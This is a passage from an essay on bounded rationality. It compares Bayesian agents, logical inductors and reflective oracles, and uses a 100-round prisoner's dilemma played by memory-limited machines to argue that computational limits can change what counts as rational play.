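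Yet the forecast of 20% was wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the forecaster could confirm this by working out how the program would respond. A Bayesian often can't check an answer this way. In the coin example, confirming that the probability of *z* = 1 is 0 means confirming that no assignment satisfies the formula.

How much the difference matters depends on the theory. If the fixed point is unique and stable, as it is for a contraction that shrinks distances substantially, approximation works much as it does for a Bayesian agent. In other cases, a rule for choosing one fixed point would give agents a definite target, but finding that point can be harder than finding an arbitrary one.

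Logical inductors are closer to the Bayesian case than reflective oracles are. Two inductors may set different prices on a given day, but both must eventually price every theorem near $1. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, both must also price "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" near 10 cents for large *n*. They can disagree forever about sentences that nobody can prove or refute. They may also disagree about a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is above 50 cents, since a price near $1 and a price near $0 would both be accurate.

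### Rationality within limits

One could instead call an agent rational if it does as well as its resources allow. Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking, and Herbert Simon developed a research programme on bounded rationality. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou end their article by calling for new concepts of rationality and equilibrium.

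A good reason to accept this view is that limits can change an ideal agent's behaviour completely, not just add errors to it. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds. In each round both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector earns 4 while the other player earns 0. Players without limits defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the 99th round either, and so on back to the first.

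Roughgarden describes research in which cooperation becomes an equilibrium when players have limited memory. Suppose two players in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma must each use a machine with fewer than 100 internal states. Tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation, needs only two. The only profitable deviation against it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, but a machine needs 100 states to count that far. Neither player can therefore do better than tit-for-tat, and both cooperate throughout. A theory of unlimited agents would predict defection in every round, which is a bad first approximation to these players.

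One objection to this view is that its standard of rationality depends on how many states the player has. Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself for a player with 99 states but not for a player with 100, and the idea of rationality doesn't determine which limit to use.

Limits on memory don't remove the fixed point either, because each player's best machine depends on the machine the other player uses. The players still need an equilibrium, but now in their choice of machines, and there are up to 200¹⁰ (about 10²³) machines with ten states. Roughgarden notes that a memory limit restricts how players carry out their strategies but not the computation used to find them, which is NP-hard in some settings.

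Treating each player as a polynomial-time algorithm that receives a description of the game limits both kinds of effort. But unless PPAD is contained in P, no such algorithm finds an equilibrium in every game, so a standard that these players can always meet must require less than equilibrium. Bounded inductive agents meet one such standard, which allows very lopsided results in matching pennies. We need to compare those results with equilibrium play to see how much the losing player has given up.
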